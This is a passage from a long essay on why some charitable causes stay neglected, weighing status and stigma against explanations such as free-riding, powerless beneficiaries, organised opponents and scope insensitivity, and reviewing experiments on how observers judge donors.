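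Hearing nothing about a cause can lower a newcomer's confidence in it a lot or hardly at all. Suppose a cause is as likely to be good as bad, and nobody ever recommends a bad one. If it is good, there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody competent has discovered this, and then a 90 per cent chance that the news has reached the newcomer. The newcomer would therefore have heard about a good cause 81 per cent of the time, so hearing nothing should lower their confidence from 50 per cent to about 16. Now suppose competent people discover only one good cause in ten, and the news reaches the newcomer half the time. Hearing nothing then lowers confidence only to about 49 per cent. People can easily overestimate the chance that they would have heard, because they imagine that anyone on earth might have made the discovery but then assume the discoverer would be someone they listen to.

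Alicorn (2010), in *But Somebody Would Have Noticed*, criticised the habit of dismissing a claim because somebody would already have noticed if it were true, and readers replied with cases on both sides. A stranger with a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is almost certainly wrong, because many capable people have looked for one. But chemists had studied carbon for more than a century before they identified C60, a stable form with football-shaped molecules. One reader had worked with somebody who saw the signal of C60 in his own doctoral data but had no time to pursue it. Another described graph cuts, a computer vision method that researchers ignored for about a decade and then used to solve several of the field's main problems. These are remembered successes, so they don't show how often it is a mistake to infer from silence that a claim is false. They do suggest asking whether anyone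 was looking, and whether a person who found something would have said so.

When a subject carries stigma, fewer people examine it, and those who come away impressed may not say so. Their silence is therefore weaker evidence against the subject than it seems.

It also matters whether people reached their conclusions separately. Suppose each person who examines a cause is twice as likely to reject it if it is bad as if it is good. If ten people examine it independently and all reject it, the odds that it is bad rise by a factor of 1,024 (2^10). If nine of them just followed the first, the odds only double. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four meanings of independence and argue that the right one depends on how people's opinions came about. For example, people who never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading article.

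The same arithmetic shows how much stigma weakens the evidence. Suppose nine people in ten would avoid the cause whatever its merits, and the tenth judges it as before, rejecting a bad cause two times out of three and a good one one time in three. A given person then avoids a bad cause about 96.7 per cent of the time and a good one about 93.3 per cent of the time. Each absence raises the odds that the cause is bad by a factor of about 1.036, so it takes about 20 absences to equal one considered rejection. A hundred absences would still raise the odds by a factor of about 33, but only if the hundred people decided independently.

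People often reject something because others did, without judging it for themselves. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, cite evidence that patients turn down good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue refused them, and that employers read a gap in a résumé as a sign that other employers rejected the applicant. Funders may likewise pass over a cause because it has gone unfunded for years. A foundation can help prevent such cascades by publishing its reasons for rejecting a cause, which give other funders much more information than a silent refusal.

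Copying isn't always a mistake, though. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could see other people's evidence, and some could also see their choices. The experiment found benefits from being able to imitate. Participants relied on others' choices almost only when the evidence was weak, which is when a sensible donor would want to know what other donors think.

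### Common sense as a starting point

Nick Beckstead (2013), in *Common sense as a prior*, goes further and argues that, as a general policy, people with unusual opinions should believe what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if that group had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. Beckstead calls the group's reasoning "elite common sense". People should choose the group by widely accepted signs of trustworthiness, such as success in business or science, because those they choose just for seeming impressive to them probably share their blind spots. As a rough guide, Beckstead suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent.

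Beckstead agrees that such people are often wrong. But markets often misprice shares too, and that doesn't mean the average investor can beat them. Someone who thinks everyone else reasons badly about charity still needs evidence that their own reasoning is better.

Beckstead thinks people shouldn't adopt a view just because its advocates win arguments. The world's cleverest creationist would easily beat an ordinary school pupil in a debate about evolution, but the pupil should hardly change their mind. People can also be right for reasons they can't give. Villagers in Java treated night blindness by dripping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into the children's eyes. The eye doctor Alfred Sommer watched them and noticed that they then fed the liver to the child, though they didn't consider this part of the cure. Liver is rich in vitamin A, which the children lacked. Donors who avoid a strange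 cause may likewise have a good reason that none of them could put into words.

The policy leaves room for neglected causes because it depends on what sensible people would think after hearing the arguments. If they have never heard the case for helping farmed fish, their present indifference is weak evidence against it. Beckstead proposes testing a cause by trying to persuade a broad range of impressive people. Repeated failure suggests the case is weak, unless those people refuse to think about the subject at all.

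Beckstead also gives common sense more weight where people have reason to care about being right, as they do about their own jobs. Most donors have less reason to care, because they get the same thanks whether a charity is useless or good, and they rarely find out which it was. Beckstead thinks the policy is weakest where people could gain a lot and lose little by ignoring common sense, and where they will learn the result fairly soon. A small grant to an odd research project often fits that description, but a career devoted to the far future does not.

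Beckstead trusts elite opinion partly because people face social penalties for saying foolish things. The view that low status leaves valuable causes neglected implies that those same penalties are a source of error. The two sides disagree about whether the opinions people mock are mostly false. If they are, fear of ridicule filters out bad causes, and a donor who ignores ridicule will fund many of them. But if people mock whatever is unfamiliar, that fear filters out good and bad causes alike.

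In a comment on the post, the programmer Wei Dai objected that elites may be unable to find out what experts really think. By Dai's account, the companies behind Blu-ray discs paid several million dollars for a copy protection system. One analyst expected it to last ten years, but it was broken within a month. Dai believed that most cryptographers privately considered such systems hopeless, but that the consultants had no reason to tell the buyers so. Beckstead replied that the executives lacked expert knowledge, which is different from lacking common sense, and that people in that position should be very unsure of themselves. Yudkowsky worried that people could decide who counted as elite after seeing which choice gave the right answer. He preferred to treat elite opinion as a first guess that other evidence could overturn. Beckstead answered that people should choose their signs of trustworthiness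 in advance and stick to them.

Supporters of unpopular causes often say that their critics haven't engaged with the arguments. Philip Trammell, in *Ingroup deference*, points out that a decision not to engage is also evidence. Sikh scholars know the arguments for Sikhism better than anyone, but they can still learn from the fact that most outsiders find it too implausible to investigate.

Trammell, an economist, allows one exception. Suppose half the population gives some idea a one-in-three chance of being true and the other half gives it one in two. A researcher who has studied the idea says one in two. Outsiders can't tell whether she is an enthusiast who found no reason to change her mind or a sceptic who found evidence for the idea. In Trammell's example the first is eight times as likely, so a sceptical outsider raises their own estimate only from 33 to 35 per cent. Someone who knows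 that she started out as a sceptic can raise theirs to 50 per cent. So people inside a movement may be justified in trusting an unusual belief if they know that its members began with ordinary views and changed their minds after doing research. If the members held the belief from the outset, insiders should move back towards everyone else's opinion. A cause that attracted eccentrics from the start fails this test, even if they have since written a great deal about it.

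### Thresholds, learning and start-up costs

The usual preference for neglected causes also relies on diminishing returns, which some problems don't have. *Against neglectedness*, a post that criticises the 80,000 Hours framework, describes problems where the work yields little or nothing until it is complete, such as developing a vaccine or eradicating a disease. If a vaccine needs $100 million of research, a $10 million donation can complete the work in a field that already has $90 million, but it achieves nothing in a field with no funding unless others fund the rest.

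The reply is that donors seldom know where the threshold is. Suppose a vaccine needs somewhere between $1 million and $1 billion, and the amount is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range. If researchers have spent $10 million without success, another $1 million has about a 2.1 per cent chance of completing the vaccine. If they have spent $100 million, the chance is about 0.4 per cent. The extra money is still about five times as likely to succeed in the less crowded field, though a tenfold difference in spending would normally suggest a tenfold advantage. When the threshold is known, as with a bill that is two votes short, the case for helping the more advanced effort is much stronger.

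Donny Feng argues that returns in most fields follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. New technologies have fixed costs, people get better with practice, and some things become more useful as others adopt them. Feng accepts that returns diminish where each piece of work stands alone, as with bed nets or campaigns that persuade companies one at a time to stop caging hens. But solar power supplied only about 7 per cent of the world's electricity even as investment in renewable energy reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025. Feng thinks that further investment in such fields can make earlier investment more valuable, and that donors who avoid them because they look crowded may overlook this effect.

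Solar power is a debatable example for donors. Its costs have tended to fall by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of total production, so an extra million dollars lowers the price less now than it did when the industry was tiny, but any reduction now applies to far more panels. Private investors also have strong reason to pursue the remaining gains, so a donor's million may replace somebody else's. Feng's second example, substitutes for meat, is closer to a field where a donor might matter, but it is hard to know in advance whether the curve there has a steep part.

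In a competitive market, a firm whose costs fall as it grows can undercut its rivals and keep expanding until the savings run out. Charities mostly can't grow this way, because they have to persuade donors that their results will improve with size, and most donors don't compare results. A field can therefore stay too small to work well, which makes it a poor choice for a small donor but possibly an excellent one for a donor rich enough to pay for the growth.

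The first person to work on a cause has to learn everything without earlier research to build on. In *A cause can be too neglected* (2020), saulius describes coming across issues that almost nobody was working on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, and at first seeing this neglect purely as an advantage. saulius recommends estimating how much good the work could do once somebody has done the groundwork. If finding out whether anything can be done for baitfish costs $500,000, the cause may be a bad use of that money but a very good use of the next $500,000. Low respect for a cause can also make the groundwork harder, since researchers and officials may not want to talk to the newcomer.

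### Counting the same advantage twice

People who assess importance, tractability and neglectedness informally can count a small budget under all three, so that the whole case for a cause rests on one fact. A problem with a small budget scores well for neglectedness. It may also score well for importance, because most of the harm remains when so few people are working on it, and for tractability, because nobody has yet taken the easy opportunities.

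On the 80,000 Hours scale, a scorer who credits a field for being small and then adds two points for its untouched opportunities overstates its value by a factor of ten.

The remedy is to ask how important the problem would be if nobody were working on it, and how tractable it is compared with equally neglected problems. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) argues that a large share of the objections to the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework are aimed at the informal version rather than the precise formula.

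*Against neglectedness* objects that this precision is empty. Because the middle terms cancel, one could replace them with the number of dragons in a fantasy novel and get the same answer. That is true, but the middle terms are there to make estimation easier, which an arbitrary number would not do. A better objection is that the formula can't handle a field with no resources, since a percentage increase on zero is undefined. People with little to go on may also give every problem about the same score for tractability. This is risky because, if other funders are at all sensible, doubling a small field should on average achieve less than doubling a large one. In the two-cause model, with nobody caring about respect, doubling the workforce would add about 69 points of good in A and 208 in B.

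### Personal fit, and doing without neglectedness

A person choosing a career has to consider how well a field suits them as well as how crowded it is. *The case against "EA cause areas"* (2021) gives the hypothetical example of a promising cancer researcher whose mother died of melanoma. Cancer research is crowded, but she has a track record and a reputation there, and she might be mediocre at developing meat substitutes. The post treats neglectedness as a special case of comparative advantage. If almost nobody works on a cause, a newcomer's advantage may be only their willingness to work on it.

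80,000 Hours does include personal fit, and a comment defending its framework noted that fit can make up to a 100-fold difference between causes. A difference that large would cancel the smaller field's 95-fold advantage in the earlier example. Fit matters much less for donors, because a cancer specialist's dollar buys the same things as anyone else's. A sense of fit may also come partly from respect. Someone who has spent ten years earning other people's approval for doing cancer research will naturally feel suited to it.

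Respect can also draw people towards neglected causes. According to the 2021 post, biologists who choose cancer research often feel inferior among effective altruists, and may introduce themselves by apologising that their work isn't really related to the movement. In that group, pandemic preparedness and lab-grown meat bring more respect than curing cancer. If so, a preference for neglected causes can create its own respect gap, and people may choose an obscure cause partly to impress their friends.

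Some effective altruists would drop neglectedness and ask only how important a problem is and how much progress the next dollar or worker could make on it. On this view, a small budget is just a hint that easy opportunities remain, and it is better to look for them directly. Money in a crowded field may be badly spent, which leaves room for a newcomer who spends well. The world spends more than $2 trillion a year on scientific research, for example, yet Coefficient Giving still found room for its grants, including support for Nobel Prize-winning work on designing proteins by computer. *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) makes a similar case for joining large social movements, arguing that extra support can speed up change already happening.

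Critics of the proposal reply that these are neglected parts of crowded fields. Protein design is a tiny part of science, and any neglected subject belongs to a larger one that isn't neglected. They add that a donor needs to know what would happen without the gift. If five foundations are ready to pay for a project, it may be important and easy and still not need a sixth. Roughly measuring how crowded a cause is also takes little effort, which helps a donor who has a thousand causes to sort through and can investigate only ten.

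Both sides want to know marginal value and differ mainly over when to stop relying on budgets. Budgets help in drawing up a list of causes to investigate, but once the list is down to ten, it is better to look directly at what the next grant would buy. Doing so can also show whether a charity working on a disreputable cause would struggle to hire experienced staff or get a meeting with a minister.

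## The case that something other than status explains neglect

A cause such as lead poisoning can be wrongly neglected even if nobody looks down on it. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have several explanations for such neglect, some of which may also explain why certain causes are disreputable. If so, the same factors would produce both the low status and the neglect, and raising a cause's status might not bring in much money.

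### People who cannot vote, pay or return a favour

Politicians help people who might vote for them, and companies help people who can pay. Foreigners, animals and people who are not yet born can do neither, so politicians and companies have little reason to work on their problems, even if they sympathize.

Brazil provides unusually good evidence about votes. Until 1994, Brazilians had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, though 23 per cent of adults could not read or write a simple note. As a result, many ballots were blank or spoiled and counted for nobody. In 1998, places with more than 40,500 registered voters switched to machines that showed the candidate's photograph and warned voters about mistakes, and the rest of the country followed in 2002. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, Fujiwara (2015) estimates that the machines in effect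 gave the vote to about a tenth of Brazilian voters, most of them poorly educated.

Voting machines in Brazil gave poor people votes that counted, without giving anyone a new reason to respect them. Poorer Brazilians rely on public health care, and the machines raised the states' health spending by 34 per cent over eight years. The share of uneducated mothers who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and fewer of their babies were underweight. Better educated mothers saw no such change. Health spending grew faster first in the states that got most of their machines early, then in those that got them late, which is hard to explain by anything except the machines.

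American women's suffrage had similar effects. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2008) finds that local public health spending rose sharply soon after women got the vote, and that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent, or about 20,000 deaths a year. It is harder here to separate the effect of power from that of respect, because the campaign that won the vote may also have raised women's standing.

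Powerlessness explains what governments and firms neglect better than it explains donors' choices. Dogs can't vote or buy things, yet American donors support animal shelters generously. Dogs do have owners who vote and donate, but many children's hospitals also have supporters with no child being treated there. Something other than power must determine which powerless groups attract sympathy.

### Benefits that nobody can keep to themselves

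Some goods benefit people whether or not they helped to pay for them. Economists call these public goods, and expect people to provide too few of them voluntarily. Mancur Olson applied this idea to groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A grain farmer would benefit from a tariff on imported grain without paying dues to the organisation that lobbies for it, and one farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide the outcome. If every farmer reasons this way, nobody lobbies, even though all of them would gain from the tariff.

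Olson gives three reasons why this gets worse as a group grows: each member receives a smaller share of the benefit, any small set of members is less likely to gain enough to pay for everyone, and organising the group costs more.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) describes protection from human extinction as an extreme case, because most of the people who would benefit have not been born. Suppose a programme against new pandemics costs $10 billion and is worth $200 billion to people now alive. A country that receives 4 per cent of that benefit gains only $8 billion, so it won't pay for the programme alone. If the programme is also worth $1.8 trillion to future people, even a world government that served only the living would count just a tenth of the total benefit. Future people would gladly pay the rest but have no way to do so.

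Bostrom observed that in 2012 academics had published fewer papers on human extinction than on dung beetles. The causes he lists include free-riding, the lack of a standard research method, the difficulty of the underlying philosophy and poor cooperation between states, but not low respect. He also notes that many of the key ideas were new, so support for the subject had little time to build.

But free-riding between countries and generations can't be the whole explanation. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They put the average American's risk of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster at about 1 per cent over the next decade. This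 estimate is very uncertain, but if it is roughly right, cutting the risk to 0.99 per cent would save about 33,000 American lives on average. American agencies often value a life saved at $10 million or more, so by their standards the cut would be worth about $330 billion to Americans alone.

A government that leaves such opportunities unused may be responding to what voters notice. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American election results with spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation beforehand, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of later damage. The political scientist Daniel Drezner similarly argues that politicians can hardly ever claim credit for preventing any kind of crisis, because voters seldom think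 about what would otherwise have happened.

Voters may care more about preparation than politicians believe. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who think legislators could win support by funding preparation. The two findings are compatible if voters favour preparation but never learn who paid for it. Either way, there is no stigma attached to a mayor who builds flood defences. The mayor gets too little credit because the benefit is invisible, and fixing that requires a different remedy from fixing stigma.

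Free-riding explains how much people give to charity in total better than how they divide it among causes. A donor to cancer research receives about as little of the benefit as a donor to pandemic prevention, yet cancer research attracts far more money. Olson thought large groups act only if they have "selective incentives", which reward people who contribute or punish those who don't. For instance, a trade union can make membership a condition of employment. In small groups, social rewards can also serve as selective incentives.

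Free-riding makes people reluctant to give to any cause without some private reward, and respect is one such reward. The sociologist Robb Willer argues that people who contribute to a group gain prestige by showing that they care about its welfare, and that this prestige motivates them to contribute more. If he is right, free-riding and respect are part of the same explanation for neglect, because a respectable cause offers a private reward that a disreputable one doesn't.

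### Small groups that gain from inaction

Olson's argument also implies that a small group can defeat a much larger one. If two firms share an industry, each gets half the benefit of any lobbying it pays for, whereas each of a million people sharing a benefit gets a millionth of it.

The United States keeps sugar prices high by restricting supply and limiting cheap imports, even though consumers lose about $1 billion a year more than producers gain. *Sugar Program* (2023), a report by GAO, the agency that audits for Congress, puts the gain to producers at $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year and the cost to consumers at $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion. That cost is only about $7 to $10 a year for each American, too little to make writing to a senator worthwhile. The gain goes mainly to a few thousand farms and can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to one of them, so their owners have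 good reason to hire lobbyists.

In the dictionary entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) points out that the poor, the unemployed and consumers are mostly unorganised everywhere. Doctors and lawyers organised early, partly because their associations could offer members referrals and insurance. The unemployed have no workplace to picket and no jobs to withhold from people who refuse to join. Olson concludes that collective action tends to favour people who are already well off.

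A cause that threatens a concentrated industry, as animal welfare threatens meat producers, faces opponents who are better organised than its supporters. But an industry can block a law more easily than it can stop a foundation from funding a campaign. Donors who stay away because they expect to lose may be judging the cause's tractability correctly. An industry can also damage its critics' reputations by portraying them as extremists. Campaigners might then blame stigma for their lack of money, even though defending their reputations would not weaken the industry's lobbyists.

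### Numbers that people don't feel

People's concern for a problem often grows much more slowly than the problem. In a 1992 survey, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much their households would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People offered about 90 times as much per bird to save 2,000 as to save 200,000.

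The survey may exaggerate the effect, because it also told people that even the largest number was only about 2 per cent of the bird population. Some may have concluded that all three losses were minor. Bostrom suspects the problem is worst for enormous numbers. He quotes Yudkowsky's observation that people who would never hurt a child may respond to talk of extinction by wondering whether humanity deserves to survive.

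If donors respond weakly to the number of victims, a very large problem will get too little money for its size even if people admire the work, as they do with saving birds. The most underfunded causes should be those whose case rests on a huge number of victims who each attract little sympathy, such as farmed fish. But this doesn't explain why two problems of similar size, such as malaria and lead poisoning, get such different amounts of money.

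### Disagreement about who matters

People may also neglect a cause because they sincerely care about other things. The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks hardly anyone tries to do the most good regardless of who benefits. Most people help particular communities or individuals, and *Doing Good Effectively is Unusual* (Chappell 2023) suggests that many don't want to consider whether the welfare of shrimp might matter more than saving a human life. Somebody who cares only about humans isn't ignoring shrimp to avoid embarrassment. Likewise, Shulman and Thornley say that many people deny that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed.

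Factual beliefs about a cause could lower both respect and funding for it. People who are sure that shrimp can't suffer will give nothing to shrimp charities and will probably find the staff a little ridiculous. A researcher comparing causes would then find that the less respected ones had less money, but raising the status of shrimp campaigners would not by itself convince anyone that shrimp suffer.

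Status can also influence values, because people learn what to value partly from those they admire. In a discussion below Chappell's essay, Wei Dai suggested that humans evolved morality to compete for local status, which would make it surprising that anyone tries to be impartial. Another commenter, titotal, gave status a much smaller role, arguing that people's values differ mainly because they grew up in different cultures and that most people sincerely believe what they say. But status can still influence sincere beliefs, because people may hold a belief they would have questioned if doing so carried no social penalty.

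When people disagree about a cause for purely moral reasons, evidence about budgets can't show that neglecting it is a mistake. For example, a supporter of shrimp welfare has to argue that shrimp matter morally.

### The objection that status can explain anything

Another commenter on Chappell's essay, JWS, complained that people who write about status seldom define it, and treat it as a "magic word that can explain anything and everything". In JWS's telling, these writers conclude that anyone who talks about status cares about it, and that anyone who doesn't must be hiding their interest.

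*The Futility of Status and Signalling*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of luxury goods. Status can explain why some people buy them, to show off their wealth, and why others don't, to show that they have no need to. It can also explain a donation to a children's hospital as an attempt to look kind, and a donation to a shrimp charity as an attempt to impress unconventional friends. Because status can explain either donation, it doesn't predict which one a donor will make. The post adds that accusations about motives derail arguments. Even if a critic of shrimp welfare cares about looking respectable, the criticism may be right.

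In *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences*, Postlewaite (1997) writes that most economists accept that people care about relative position but have been reluctant to include it in their models because it allows almost any behaviour. Bilancini makes the point formally in a doctoral thesis. If people may care about anything, then for any set of data there are preferences that would produce it. Olson avoided a similar problem in his own theory by refusing to define a "small" group as any group that manages to act, because nothing could then have refuted the theory.

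Defenders of status explanations can give up the claim that status lies behind everything. One reply to the LessWrong post pointed out that a person who seeks status should be annoyed when a manager presents their idea without crediting them, and that someone who doesn't mind probably isn't seeking it. The post's author accepted that status predicts behaviour when it is one motive among several, and objected only to treating it as the motive for everything. Even Hanson, in an interview on Conversations with Tyler, mentioned scratching oneself as something people don't do to impress anyone.

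Evolutionary psychologists have faced the same complaint for decades, that their ideas can't be tested. *Evolutionary Psychology is Falsifiable* (2026) replies with specific hypotheses that researchers tested and refuted, such as the idea that women's preferences in men shift around ovulation. These show that a broad approach can produce claims that can be proven wrong, though that doesn't make the approach itself testable. Similarly, "foundations give less to fish welfare because it embarrasses their staff" can be tested, though "people want respect" may be too vague.

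Postlewaite's own solution is to treat status as a means to something else. In one model he describes, people care only about what they and their children consume, but the rich marry the rich, so families save more to move up. If men instead inherit their status regardless of wealth, families in an otherwise identical society save less. Such a model can be used to predict who will respond to status and how. For example, if respect matters to researchers mainly because it leads to jobs and grants, a cause's low status should deter a young researcher looking for a permanent post more than a professor who already has one.

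### Predictions that separate the explanations

Researchers can test whether low status leads to neglect if they measure a cause's status separately from its funding. They first have to specify whose respect they mean. They could then ask those people how much they would admire someone who worked on each of several causes. Finally, they could check whether the answers predict budgets among causes of similar size and difficulty.

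A correlation between low status and low funding wouldn't show that status causes neglect. Money can also raise a cause's status by creating famous institutes and well-paid posts, and a belief that shrimp don't matter would lower both respect and funding for work on shrimp. Changing one thing at a time, such as whether donations are anonymous, is more informative. If people avoid a cause because of what others will think, they should give it a larger share of their donations when nobody can find out. The share matters more than the total, because anonymity may make people give less to everything. This test could still miss some of the influence of status, because people may keep avoiding a subject in private out of habit.

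Endorsements provide another test, but an expert's support is also evidence that a cause is good. A better endorser would be somebody donors admire who has no expertise in the subject. Fame alone attracts attention, so researchers would also need to compare the result with an endorsement from somebody equally famous but less admired.

The explanations can all be partly true of the same cause. For each one, the table gives the result to expect if only that explanation applied.

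| Reason for neglect | If donors choose anonymously | If an admired non-expert endorses the cause | What should raise funding most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low standing | Its share of donations rises | Funding rises | More respect for its supporters |
| Sound judgement | Its share stays the same | Little lasting change | New evidence that the cause is better than it looked |
| Powerless beneficiaries | Its share stays the same | Little change | Votes or money for the beneficiaries |
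| Free-riding | Donations to all causes may fall | Little change | Taxes or agreements that make everyone pay |
| Organised opponents | Its share stays the same | Little change | A weaker or divided industry |
| Insensitivity to numbers | Its share stays the same | Little change | Comparing problems of different sizes side by side |
| Different values | Its share stays the same | Little change unless values change too | Arguments or experiences that change who people think matters |

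## Do people admire the giving that does the most good?

The claim assumes that respect doesn't closely match merit. Researchers can test a small version of this assumption by describing donors who do different amounts of good and asking people what they think of them. If admiration closely matched the good done, the claim would fail.

### What observers reward

In *Impediments to Effective Altruism*, Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018) told 227 people at an American university about a Mr Peterson, who gave money to one of three departments at a medical research centre. An independent firm had rated how much patients would benefit from extra money in each department. Participants saw all three ratings and learned that Mr Peterson had picked either the highest-rated department or the lowest-rated one.

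On a seven-point scale, people who saw Mr Peterson pick the best department rated his altruism at 5.78 on average, and people who saw him pick the worst rated it at 5.19. The gap is 0.62 standard deviations, a measure of how much individual ratings vary, and psychologists usually call an effect of that size medium. So observers do reward effectiveness when they are shown the figures. They were much stricter when he was the centre's president and was spending its money. Picking the worst department then lowered his rating from 5.75 to 4.30, or 1.49 standard deviations. People seem to think that a private donor is freer than an official to please himself. A useless grant should therefore do more harm to the reputation of a foundation's staff than a useless gift does to a private donor's, provided other people can tell that it was useless.

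People usually don't admire giving for how much good it does. Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021) suggest in *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism* that people came to reward acts that are well defined and easy to see because the effects of helping have historically been hard to track. Five experiments published in 2020 support this account. Participants paid more attention to effectiveness when helping themselves or their families than when giving to charity, so they evidently understood the numbers. But observers who could reward donors gave little weight to how effective, or even how large, a gift was.

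This conflicts with Mr Peterson's ratings less than it seems to, because Berman's observers saw the scores side by side and only had to notice whether the donor had picked the highest or the lowest. Published comparisons might therefore lead people to respect donors more in line with their impact, at least if they read the comparisons and accept the figures. Such comparisons are easier to make between three departments of one research centre than between malaria and fish farming.

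Observers also respond to things that make no difference to the recipient. People usually judge painful or demanding help as more moral than easy help with the same results, according to *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers*. They are also more willing to sponsor a friend whose fundraising is painful. Nemirow (2022), in *The Sacrifice Halo*, suggests that a sacrifice is convincing evidence of a generous character. Choosing an effective charity costs the donor nothing extra, so it may show little about the donor except that they did some research.

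Doing good can lower a person's reputation. Hafenbrädl (2026), in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, asked 798 Americans about Andy, who volunteers for many hours a week only because he wants a date with the manager, Kim. Some read that he served soup in a homeless shelter, others that he served coffee in a coffee shop. On a nine-point scale of morality, Andy scored 4.63 at the shelter and 5.33 at the coffee shop, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. Hafenbrädl thinks people reserve respect for those who have made a sacrifice to earn it, and treat anyone else who seems to claim it as a cheat. When Andy told Kim his real reason at the start, his scores were nearly equal, at 5.07 for the shelter and 5.09 for the coffee shop.

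This is one of the more reliable results in the field. Hafenbrädl repeated an experiment that other researchers had already published and replicated, and he set out his hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. He also cites the real case of Daniel Pallotta, whose company raised more than $305 million for charities. The public was outraged to learn that Pallotta earned close to $400,000. The company collapsed, and donations to the charities fell sharply.

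In *Charity or Solidarity?*, Trenfield, Szanton and colleagues (2026) compared how people judged donors who did the same amount of good. In the first of their seven studies, 100 Americans read about two men who each gave $100 to a local organisation, Will because he valued generosity and Jon because he valued justice. Sixty-four of them thought Will was more genuine, and 60 thought better of his motive. But in later studies, when the donors described their motives themselves, the one who valued generosity seemed less moral, less warm and less competent than the one who valued justice. Both kinds of donor lost respect by talking about their gifts. In a different set of experiments, even a gift a hundred times larger did not make up for the disapproval a donor received for revealing his identity.

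A penalty for talking about one's giving affects every cause, but it probably harms unfamiliar ones more. Donors to a children's hospital can keep quiet without hurting the hospital because it is already well known, but a charity for farmed fish needs its supporters to bring the subject up.

### Donors who seem cold

Effective altruists ask donors to compare charities by cost-effectiveness, but doing so may make other people think less of them. *Does maximizing good make people look bad?* (Montealegre, Bush and colleagues, 2025) compared "deliberators", who choose a charity this way, with "empathizers", who respond to their feelings for the people in need. Across seven studies, observers considered deliberators less moral and less desirable as social partners. People also predicted this reaction accurately. When the researchers drew attention to reputation, participants became more likely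 to give to causes that evoked more empathy but did less good per dollar. This result bears on both steps of the claim because it connects respect to the choice between causes, which few other experiments do.

The penalty, however, is for how a donor chooses, not which cause they choose. Somebody who supports fish welfare because they can't bear the thought of fish suffocating is an empathizer, while somebody who picks a children's hospital from a spreadsheet is a deliberator. A cause suffers from the penalty only if few donors choose it out of empathy. That may well be true of preventing future pandemics, which have no victims yet to feel sorry for.

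Other experiments examine whom the donor helps. In *Biased benevolence*, Law, Campbell and Gaesser (2021) described people who could use the same resources either to help someone close to them or to do more good by helping socially distant others. Across four studies, observers found it less morally acceptable to help the distant people. They also thought worse of the helper's relationships and cooperated less with the helper. The result held when the socially close and distant people were equally far away physically, so geography doesn't explain it.

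These experiments provide some of the best evidence for the first step, because many neglected causes benefit foreigners, animals or people not yet born, who are all socially distant from most donors. But the evidence is indirect, because Law and colleagues studied donors who pass over somebody close to them, and a person who switches from one distant cause to another passes over nobody they know.

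Observers may have good reasons for their reaction. *The costs of being consequentialist* reports that people judged those who would help several strangers instead of one relative to be less loyal, and were less keen to have them as a friend or spouse. Anyone choosing a friend might sensibly prefer a person who will help them even when that help would do more good elsewhere. But how good a friend a donor would make doesn't affect whether the donation saves lives, so even sensible observers can fail to give the most respect to the giving that does the most good.

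People may be less suspicious of impartial altruists they know well. *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* reports that people close to real altruists of this kind don't describe their relationships as worse. Good Good Good's *No more 'heart vs. head'* adds that people who donate organs to strangers often have strong, stable relationships with those closest to them, although nobody yet knows whether effective altruists suffer socially. Friends who felt neglected may have drifted away before any researcher could ask them. Still, if it is mainly strangers who think less of these altruists, that should matter less to someone with settled friendships than to a student who has just arrived at university.

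Caring about distant people does not in itself make someone look bad, either. In the two studies of *Against Empathy Bias*, with 604 participants, observers thought best of equal empathy for everyone, though they preferred empathy for people close to the empathizer over empathy for strangers. A campaigner for a distant cause may therefore be able to avoid much of the penalty by showing warmth towards the beneficiaries and not appearing to abandon anyone nearer. If so, part of the cause's low standing comes from how its supporters present it, which they can change.

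### Donors with no audience

Fear of disapproval can't be the only reason donors overlook effective charities, because donors also do so when nobody they know is watching. Berman and colleagues asked 401 people online to imagine either donating $250 to a charity or investing it in a stock. A website known for its accuracy had rated 18 options by how much good, or how much profit, each dollar would produce. Only 32 per cent chose the top-rated charity, while 50 per cent chose the top-rated stock.

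Participants took the ratings into account, since picking at random would have put only about 6 per cent of them on the top charity. The number of options, 18, doesn't explain the result alone, because when another group had only three to choose from, 46 per cent picked the best charity and 64 per cent the best stock.

People appear to treat charity as a matter of taste. When Berman and colleagues asked 126 people how much various choices should depend on personal preference, charity scored 4.85 out of 7, about the same as choosing a restaurant (4.74) and well above choosing a medical treatment (3.42). Another 404 people gave advice to Mary, whose $100 could either feed five children in Africa for a month or buy two hours of job training for one homeless person nearby. Those who read that Mary felt attached to her local community leaned towards the job training, even though they thought the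 African charity did more good.

Participants knew which charity was more effective and recommended the other one, so their advice is hard to explain as a factual mistake. It fits better with the earlier explanation that people sincerely value different things. It also doesn't suggest stigma, since people don't look down on donors for feeding hungry children.

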